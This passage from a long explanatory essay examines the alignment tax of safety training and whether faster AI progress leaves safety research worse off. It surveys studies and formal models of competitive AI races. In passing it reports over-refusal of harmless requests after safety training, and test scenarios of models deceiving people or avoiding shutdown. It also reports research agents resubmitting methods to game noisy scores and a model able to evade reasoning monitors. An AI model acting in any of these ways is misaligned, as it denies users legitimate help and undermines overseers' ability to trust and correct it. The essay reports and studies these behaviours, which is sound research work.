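Low-rank training, or LoRA, limits the changes in another way. It freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adjustment to it needs only about 131,000. Mou and colleagues argue that for refusals, such an adjustment lies mostly in directions the model doesn't use for its other abilities. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.5 percent on MMLU after LoRA refusal training, compared with 9.3 percent after full training on the same data, and attacks designed to get harmful answers succeeded less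 than 1 percent of the time with either method. Yet in the Qwen comparison above, LoRA had a larger alignment tax than ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments used different data and settings, so neither result shows how large LoRA's tax is in general.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from rewards. Another model grades its answers to harmful requests on criteria such as whether the reasoning recognises the danger and whether the answer offers safe advice. A program checks its maths and programming answers. *SAVeR²* changes the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If the safety gradient in the two-weight example were (3, 4) instead of (−3, 4), a safety step would also help with ordinary tasks. *SAVeR²* would leave this gradient unchanged, while the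 method above would remove the part that helps with ordinary tasks.

They prove an upper limit on the remaining tax,

tax ≤ (L/2) Σ η²‖d‖²,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change, η is the step size and d the combined safety and reasoning direction at each step. Since the step size is squared, twice as many steps of half the size would halve the limit, if the directions kept the same length. The proof covers the average reward on the reasoning tasks, so it gives no guarantee for any particular benchmark.

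Sun, Liu and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax. Their 7-billion-parameter model's safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on five general tests fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. But its score on one of the five, the programming test LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. When they aligned the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrongly refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests before alignment and 22.3 percent afterwards, even though the training included harmless requests to prevent this. Without those requests in the training, it wrongly refused 47.7 percent.

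Projection also accounts for only part of the result. Without projection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH500 instead of 93.1. Leaving out the reasoning problems mixed into the training had the same effect.

### Alignment during pretraining

All these methods add safety to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to add it during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. For one model, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 percent of the data, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

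They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which involved misconduct such as deceiving people or avoiding being shut down. The model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with them. On scenarios from textbooks, for which they had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. A large difference remained after both models went through the same further training for helpfulness and safety. With a prompt calling for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34 percent without the extra documents and 9 percent with them.

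The ordinary model averaged 49 percent accuracy on seven general benchmarks, and the model trained with the extra documents throughout averaged 45 percent. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, or in a short final stage, gave 47 percent. The losses appeared on different tests depending on when the documents were added. Adding them throughout training lowered accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 66 to 55 percent. Adding them in the short final stage lowered it only to 63 percent but reduced the MMLU score by 6 points.

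This inconsistency suggests that chance played some part. Tice and colleagues couldn't check, because each run took about 20,000 hours of high-end processor time and they had no money for repeats. They also point out that other researchers had selected the original web text partly for high scores on several of these benchmarks, so almost any added text might lower those scores.

If the results hold for larger models, the method would require little training. The short final stage used 1 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the total. After further training, the model still chose the misaligned action only 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the documents were present throughout. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't do such tasks.

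### Cases in which alignment improved performance

The best-known claim of a negative alignment tax comes from OpenAI and concerns *process supervision*, which rewards a model for each sound step of reasoning, whereas *outcome supervision* rewards only the right final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with each method and used it to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each maths problem. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, and the outcome-supervised model for 72.4 percent.

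"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes process supervision as safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and gives no credit for a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. Process supervision also performed better, so the paper says it has a negative alignment tax and expresses hope that this will encourage developers to use it.

There are several reasons for caution. People had to rate about 800,000 steps, so the method had a substantial development tax. Steps in maths are also more clearly right or wrong than those in most work, and Lightman and colleagues said they didn't know how far the result would extend beyond maths. The baseline has also improved since then. Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-R1 matched the benchmark performance of OpenAI's o1 through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, which for maths check only the final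 answer. A developer who required human ratings for every step today might well fall behind one who didn't, so a method that had a negative tax in 2023 could now have a positive one.

Some of the newer experiments also produced gains. When Xie and colleagues used a form of LoRA to train their 7-billion-parameter model on restated refusals, its safety average rose from 38.3 to 98.7 percent and its reasoning average from 57.8 to 59.2. This is a better case than the comparison of GPT-4 with its base model, because the baseline here was already a useful reasoning model. But the same training on the original refusals changed almost nothing, not even safety, so it is unclear how much these gains depended on the training settings.

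The 14-billion-parameter model in *SAVeR²* also became safer while its average score on five general tests rose from 73.4 to 73.8. One more correct answer on AIME24, which has 30 problems, accounts for more than the whole gain. It raised the model's AIME24 score by 3.3 points and the five-test average by 0.7. *SAVeR²* defines the tax as zero for any improvement, so its measure of the tax couldn't have shown a gain.

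Larger gains can come from something other than alignment. When Mou and colleagues fully trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of refusals and three times as many general examples, its MMLU score rose from 54.5 to 63.4. The general examples probably explain the improvement, since full training on refusals alone had reduced the score to 9.3. A developer who didn't care about safety could have used the general examples alone. Commenters raised this objection to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, and it applies to any experiment that adds safety data and ordinary training data at the same time. To show that safety itself improved performance, an experimenter would also have to train a model on only the ordinary data.

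### What the benchmark results leave out

Small differences between scores are often due to chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 40 percent on the 30 problems of AIME24, this is about 9 points. SafeChain reduced s1.1-32B's AIME24 score from 40 to 30 percent, a difference of three problems that could easily be due to chance. DirectRefusal reduced the same model's score on the 500 problems of MATH500 from 91.6 to 48.8 percent. Those scores have standard errors of only about 1 and 2 points, so the loss is far too large to be due to chance.

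*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could barely distinguish between the best models any longer. Such a benchmark can hide an alignment tax, because two models may get nearly the same score even if one is much better at harder work.

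Most of these studies also define alignment narrowly. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, then count how many it still answers. One example request in Huang and colleagues' paper asks for a Spanish swear word. Refusing that is very different from being honest or accepting oversight, and the tax for those could be higher or lower. Tice and colleagues come closest to measuring it, but they test models only with written scenarios.

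The choice of models is another limitation. Most have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the experimenters could align them only after someone else had finished training them. Companies that build their own models can make alignment part of training. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's last stage of training for R1 aimed both to make the model more helpful and harmless and to improve its reasoning. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal therefore shows how much a crude method can reduce performance, but gives little idea of how much a company with a large alignment team loses. The only measure of general ability reported for DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest model here, is MMLU.

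Developers have published measurements of how some safeguards affect commercial systems. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that a safeguard against misuse of Anthropic's Claude models increased the computing needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent and led to the refusal of an additional 0.38 percent of real traffic. On Leike's measure, the increase in computing is an alignment tax well above the 10 percent that he feared might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The 23.7 percent figure is for one early version, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to reduce it. It also excludes the researchers' time and any effect of the additional refusals on customers with legitimate requests.

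## Whether faster capability progress leaves safety research worse off

Before developers can pay any alignment tax, researchers have to find a method, and that takes time. The argument that rapid capability progress harms safety research has four premises:

1. Stronger AI systems take more safety knowledge to make safe than weaker ones do.
2. Researchers need time to produce this knowledge.
3. Faster capability progress leaves less time before systems of any given strength arrive.
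4. Faster progress doesn't make safety researchers so much more productive that they make up for the lost time.

If these premises are all true, developers will know less about safety when they reach each new level of capability. The second premise is hard to deny, and the third is true almost by definition. People mostly dispute the fourth, because faster progress also gives safety researchers better models sooner.

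### The safety range and the capability frontier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a simple model of the problem in a series of essays on how to solve alignment. The model places all AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

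Suppose the frontier is at 10 and the range reaches 14. If the frontier advances by 4 a year and the range by 2, the gap shrinks by 2 a year and the frontier leaves the range after two years. If the frontier advances by only 2 a year, it stays inside. This example assumes that safety progress keeps its pace when capability progress slows, which critics of the argument deny.

Carlsmith says developers need three things to stay inside the range: safety progress, which extends it; risk evaluation, which shows where its edge is; and *capability restraint*, the ability to hold back when the frontier gets too close to the edge. He compares them to what explorers need in a dark cave where patches of slime on the floor give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they must be able to stand still until the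 lamp has melted it.

Carlsmith calls the model highly simplified. Real systems are strong in some ways and weak in others, safety is a matter of probability, and a developer who could build a system safely may still build it carelessly. A commenter on *AI for AI safety*, a later essay in the series, objected that safety depends on much more than a system's capability. A company that did everything right might be able to safely deploy a far more capable system than it could with its actual staff and habits. If so, haste can shrink the safety range in practice even when nobody's knowledge has changed.

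### Less time, outdated methods and fewer researchers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider a race that makes AI development twice as fast at every point. Safety researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before developers replaced it. They would make less progress with each generation, and so less in total by the time AI reached any given level of capability.

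Some safety methods also stop working on stronger models, as Leike expected RLHF to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note a similar limit for *AI control*, which uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm even from a misaligned model. Most researchers in that field admit that its methods work only up to some level of capability. Faster progress means developers will need replacements sooner, but it may not speed up the work of finding them.

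Some safety research is useful only if developers can hold a model back. A test may show that a new model deceives its users, but this does little good if competition forces the company to release the model anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race therefore reduces both the value of existing safety research and the amount of new research.

Competition can also draw people and computing power away from safety work, because a company in a race has an obvious incentive to put its best engineers on the next model. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a news report that the company broke this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. This is one case, and it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

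### How much knowledge a slower pace buys

Let c be the level of capability, v(c) the speed of progress at that level, in levels per month, and r(c) the amount of safety knowledge that researchers produce per month while the frontier is at that level. A small step dc takes dc/v(c) months. During that time researchers produce r(c) × dc/v(c) of knowledge. Adding up all the steps to level C gives the total on arrival:

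K(C) = ∫₀^C r(c)/v(c) dc.

Halving v everywhere doubles 1/v, so K(C) doubles at every level. This is true whatever the shape of r, even if the productivity of safety research depends wholly on how capable the available models are.

In the following made-up example, stronger models alone make researchers ten times more productive at the third stage of capability than at the first.

| Stage | Knowledge per month | Total at end of stage, 6 months each | Total at end of stage, 12 months each |
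|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 42 | 84 |
| 3 | 20 | 162 | 324 |

If the danger comes from what AI systems can do, the two cases should be compared at the same stage, where researchers in the slower case always have more safety knowledge. Comparing the cases by date gives the opposite impression. After 18 months, researchers in the faster case have 162 units of knowledge, while those in the slower case have 24 + 6 × 5 = 54, so fast progress seems to have tripled safety knowledge. But by then the faster developers have reached the end of stage 3, and the slower ones are only halfway through stage 2.

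The slower pace still doubles total safety knowledge if half of all existing knowledge becomes obsolete whenever a new stage begins. The totals at the end of stage 3 are then 138 at the faster pace and 276 at the slower one. At either pace, 87 percent of the remaining knowledge comes from stage 3, which makes time at the highest level more valuable than time earlier on.

Diminishing returns weaken the result. If researchers find the easy answers first, so that each advance takes twice as much work once they know twice as much, then dK/dt = r/K. Safety knowledge then grows with the square root of accumulated work, and halving the speed of capability progress raises the knowledge reached at each capability level by a factor of √2, or 41 percent. Competition for staff increases the loss from faster progress. Without diminishing returns, if a race doubles the speed of capability progress and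 moves a fifth of safety researchers to other work, safety knowledge at each capability level falls to 0.8/2, or 40 percent of what it would have been.

The extra knowledge from a slower pace changes the outcome only if making stage 3 systems safe takes between 162 and 324 units. Both groups in the table have enough if it takes 100, and neither does if it takes 1,000. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody knows how much work the main technical problems need, and conclude that it is unwise to bet on a small amount. That is a reasonable precaution, but without an estimate of the work needed, the formula can't be used to calculate how much safer a slower pace would be.

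### The case that safety research needs stronger models

Safety researchers want strong models partly so they can study them. A model that can't plan can't scheme against its overseers, and a method that keeps a weak model honest may fail on a strong one. So researchers with only weak models may spend years on the wrong problems.

The other reason is to use the models as researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to align superintelligence step by step. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Google DeepMind's safety plans also allow for AI systems that improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. In *The Checklist*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. He worries that Anthropic could fail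 to secure enough computing power, fail at a major pretraining run, or miss an important technical shift.

This means that r rises with c in the formula, perhaps steeply. The table already assumes a tenfold rise, and the slower pace still doubles safety knowledge. So showing that safety research depends on capabilities isn't enough to defend faster progress.

Bowman's argument is about a company's position relative to its rivals. If every company advanced at half the speed, Anthropic would be just as close to the frontier and would have twice as long to study each of its models. It gives safety researchers a good reason to work at a leading company, and gives that company a reason to keep up, but it doesn't give the industry as a whole a reason to go faster.

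Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that progress on capabilities helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that safety work surprisingly helped capabilities too. Some evidence supports this. The largest language models follow instructions and recognise harmful requests far better than the small models of a few years ago, and RLHF worked better on Anthropic's larger models than on its smaller ones.

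Christiano replied that what matters is how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability. If smart systems will understand that they mustn't kill people, they are nothing to fear, but getting them sooner doesn't help, because less capable systems were never going to kill anybody. He could imagine a period in which AI is already dangerous and becomes less so as it gets smarter, for instance because some systems defend people against others. Faster progress would help then, but he thought AI had clearly not reached that point.

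Christiano accepted Altman's claim for accidents. A smarter system is less likely to misread a situation and crash a car or start a war, so faster progress can reduce such harm. He considered such accidents a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. Christiano and Altman therefore disagree more about which dangers matter most than about what capability progress has done for today's products.

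The best argument for speed is that time spent at low levels of capability may teach safety researchers almost nothing. If researchers in the table could learn nothing useful before stage 3, developers could rush through the first two stages without setting back safety research. Even if early research has some value, developers may do better to spend more of the time at later stages. Suppose they spend three months on each of the first two stages and twelve on the third. The total is still 18 months, but researchers end up with 6 + 15 + 240 = 261 units of knowledge instead of 162.

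In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" where AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can hold back for only a limited time, he thinks they should spend most of that time in the sweet spot.

The plan depends on developers slowing down after they have hurried, because otherwise hurrying only shortens the total time. Carlsmith admits that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger and promises to slow down at the last moment. Holding back earlier might also make it easier to hold back later, because companies and governments would have practised it. The sweet spot is also dangerous, since the systems there are close to being able to overpower people and could speed up capability research. Someone who accepts the argument for hurrying through the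 early stages should therefore want strong evidence that the later slowdown will happen.

Christiano also opposed building bigger models sooner in order to study their safety problems sooner. He argued that researchers can do most of that work when the models eventually arrive, and until then can do research that suits existing models. He thought people overvalue being the first to do the easiest research. He called the question complicated and his answer a best guess, but said that the opposing arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't persuaded him.

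### Automated alignment research

The speed of progress and the productivity of safety research may both rise for the same reason, although the formula treats them as separate. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help to build more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems they can trust to improve safety, which gives them safe access to the next, more capable systems. Whether faster progress leaves safety research worse off depends on which loop runs faster.

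Suppose AI researchers make capability progress ten times faster. If they also make safety research ten times more productive at each capability level, r/v stays the same, and developers reach every level with as much safety knowledge as before. If they make safety research only five times more productive, the knowledge gained at each level halves. Premise 4 is then true, even though safety research has become more productive.

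Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can do one kind of safety research. They asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and saw the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. A separate program disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

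For all ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Top-ranked methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed methods for seven of the failures, and each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

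This comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts with noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The researchers' most relevant experiment for the future used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, produced a model that scored 65 percent in simulated conversations that tested for the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising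 for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the researchers don't know whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

These results are good evidence that capable models can make some safety research much faster. They are weaker evidence about the research that matters most for preventing AI takeover, because the agents had clear scores to improve. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed yet, and other failures may appear only when a model works for days, so a single experiment takes far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

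A lack of reliable feedback also makes cheating harder to catch. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. No such attempt became a reported result, but the agents didn't try very hard to escape detection, and ones that tried harder could manipulate the tests themselves.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) see the same difficulty across the field. They leave open whether automation will speed up capability research more than safety research, but think that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. For example, a failed method can look successful if the model hides its misbehaviour. They found little data on whether AI tools raise productivity in safety teams and other teams by different amounts, so nobody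 can yet say whether r is keeping up with v. They recommend that companies collect this data.

Stronger models may also be harder to oversee. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions, but that under adversarial conditions it could evade monitors that read its written reasoning. A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to monitor, and counting bad actions won't show whether researchers understand the new model as well as the old one.

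Some people doubt that AI can do much useful alignment research until people have made radical progress without it. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, think even this progress would require people with enhanced intelligence. If they are right, r hardly rises with c, and getting stronger models sooner helps safety researchers very little. Carlsmith is more optimistic and thinks it would be foolish to give up on automated research now. But he still wants as much time as possible if alignment turns out to be hard, because AIs, like humans, need time to do research.

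### Whether the gains from a delay would last

Safety knowledge doubles in the table only if the safety research effort stays steady. If capability progress slows by half and safety research also shrinks by half, there is no gain. This could happen if companies earn less from new models and cut their safety teams, or if a ban on AI development also covers the experiments that safety researchers need. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith therefore wants any restraint to leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI.

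A developer can also protect safety research during a slowdown. In 2026, while many of OpenAI's workloads involving Astra were on hold for security reasons, the company prioritized safety and alignment work as it moved them to more secure systems. This was a temporary measure at one company, and some safety work presumably had to wait too, but it suggests that safety effort needn't fall as far as capability effort.

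Another objection to delay is that developers may catch up quickly once it ends. Chips can keep getting cheaper and algorithms better during the delay. These unused improvements form an *overhang*, which lets developers pass through several levels of capability in quick succession afterwards. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could do harm, since society would have had no chance to adapt to the accumulated progress.

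The table shows when an overhang cancels the benefit. Suppose developers normally spend six months on each stage but pause for a year at the end of stage 2. Safety researchers gain 12 × 5 = 60 units. If the developers pass through stage 3 in three months instead of six, the researchers lose 3 × 20 = 60 units, leaving no net gain. If stage 3 takes two months, they end up with 20 fewer units than without the pause.

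If researchers had produced 5 units a month in stage 3 as well, rushing through it in three months would have lost them only 15 of the 60 units they gained. The overhang objection is therefore strongest for people who think that safety research depends heavily on strong models. They have reason to oppose an early pause followed by a rush, but also to support a slowdown in stage 3, when each month of research is most productive. Carlsmith favours continued restraint over a single pause after which the race resumes. Developers would face a check at every new level before they could go on to the next, which would leave less room for a sudden rush.

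Rivals who don't take part in a pause can catch up with a leader who does. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up after about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and with less computing power, but AI systems doing research could speed up progress again. He concludes that an international agreement to limit computing power could work for at least a few years, but that a pause of several decades would be much harder to maintain.

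Delay also has drawbacks outside safety research. People keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. The risk of such a pandemic may grow during the delay if existing AI systems make biological weapons easier to produce. Carlsmith also worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian countries, and that whoever enforces a worldwide limit might gain too much power.

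He gives rough figures for the first two of these costs. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

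Suppose the risk from misaligned AI is 20 percent and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers it by 2 percentage points and the second by 1.8. With Carlsmith's figure for the death rate, delay is in the interest of people now alive for about ten years. Bostrom, in a 2026 analysis of only their interests, assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which gives a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, even the first year of delay is not quite worthwhile for them. If only the survival of humanity counts, delay is worthwhile for nearly 30 years. The result depends far more on these choices, and on the invented rate at which research lowers the risk, than on whether the initial risk is 20 or 30 percent.

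Time can also help people who don't work on AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better alignment methods won't stop criminals from getting AI or produce an agreement between China and the United States. Parliaments need time to debate and pass laws, and stronger models can speed this up only a little. Such work would justify some delay even if automated researchers solved the technical problems quickly, but it doesn't justify waiting for a proof that AI is completely safe. Carlsmith's reasoning favours going ahead once another year of delay would add more risk elsewhere than it removes, even if some risk of misalignment remains.

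## Why competing developers ignore part of the cost of speed

A developer deciding whether to wait another month weighs different costs from those Carlsmith weighed for society. By waiting, the developer loses a month of income and perhaps its lead over a rival, while much of the benefit of the added safety goes to others. Economic models of AI races calculate how much faster or more carelessly companies develop AI as a result.

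### Races in which caution loses ground

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is *enmity*. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

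Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. It loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when

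s = μ/(en),

as long as this is below 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

The probability of disaster in this race rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two teams knows its own capability, or if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among players in a simple race game. That finding came from exploratory analysis. The experiment also didn't test whether players ignore harm to others, because the risk in the game fell on the player who took it.

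Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy performance p and safety s with the same resource, computing power:

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how effectively extra compute improves performance and safety, while A and B are constants. The parameter θ represents the alignment tax, or how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

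When compute gets cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. If they double both amounts, the odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and a high tax of θ = 2, the factor is 0.71, so cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and a disaster becomes less likely. Identical developers therefore become safer when compute gets more expensive only if θ is greater than α/β.

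Subsidising one developer can lower safety at first, because the developer may use the subsidy to compete harder. If the subsidy is so large that rivals can barely compete, the developer no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can spend its subsidised compute on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer who is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes matters worse. These results come from solving the equations for chosen values. Nobody knows the real θ, and there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

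### What a month of delay is worth

Neither of these models includes calendar time, so neither can show what a company gives up by waiting. Gan's model does include it. It covers a takeoff period that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed, each company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, because compute doubles every six months and better AI speeds up the research.

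The hazard rate at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having systems of capability F in use. The second is the danger of moving to stronger systems whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with Ḟ, the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. It grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

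The hazard adds up to a total H over the whole takeoff. In Gan's baseline, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent.

Slower research lowers H because companies reach each level with more safety knowledge, but it also raises H because they spend more months exposed to the danger at that level. At full speed, arriving a month later lowers H by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction the *value of a month*, which here is 0.083, or 8.3 percent, after rounding. If the whole industry took that month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. If researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and the value of a month would be negative.

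### What each company counts

Suppose three companies race, and one speeds up to arrive a month earlier. That company creates a third of the industry's hazard, so H rises by about 2.75 percent, a third of 8.3. A catastrophe would destroy what all three companies own, but the company counts only its own loss. If it counted all three losses, the cost would be the full 8.3 percent.

The company also gains from arriving early. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, getting its income a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent. It also has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, market leadership, which Gan assumes makes up half of the industry's total value. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins this prize with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33. For a one-month lead, the better odds are worth 2.5 percent. The total gain of 2.75 percent exactly balances the company's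 share of the damage, so it has no reason to slow down.

For the three companies together, the calculation is very different. One of them will win the prize in any case, so if all three arrive a month earlier, they gain only the 0.25 percent from earlier income. They would do best to keep slowing down until another month of delay is worth no more than that. With N companies, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the total value, and a contest in which each month's lead multiplies the odds of winning by e^κ, the two stopping points are

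racing: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 8.3 percent

common rule: V = r = 0.25 percent,

where V is the value of a month. The common rule sets one research share for all the companies, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. The table also gives two imaginary cases, each of which removes one reason for racing. The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and he reports the other figures himself.

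| Case | Compute for capability research (%) | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Each counts all three companies' losses | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

More competitors make catastrophe more likely. Two companies would put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Four companies would put in the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent probability.

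### The prize compared with the shared danger

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of this reduction attributed to the contest for the prize depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction and the hazard externality for 35 percent.

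The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A company that counts only a third of the damage behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to how valuable a month's delay must be before a racing company will wait. When each company counts all the damage, the same contest adds only 2.5 points.

The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if he does it first and 20 percent if he does it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12 percent, each month of delay prevents so little harm that impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make companies race at full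 speed, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the probability in his model should be higher than most published estimates, because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. But with the survey figures, the model doesn't support the conclusion that the prize is the main problem.

"Hazard externality" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only the losses that companies impose on one another. A company that took the deaths of customers and bystanders into account would count far more than three times its own loss, and the prize would influence it less. The contest is itself a kind of externality, because any increase in one company's chance of winning reduces its rivals' chances. Gan's percentages therefore divide up only the harm that competitors do to each other.

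### Assumed inputs and failed cases

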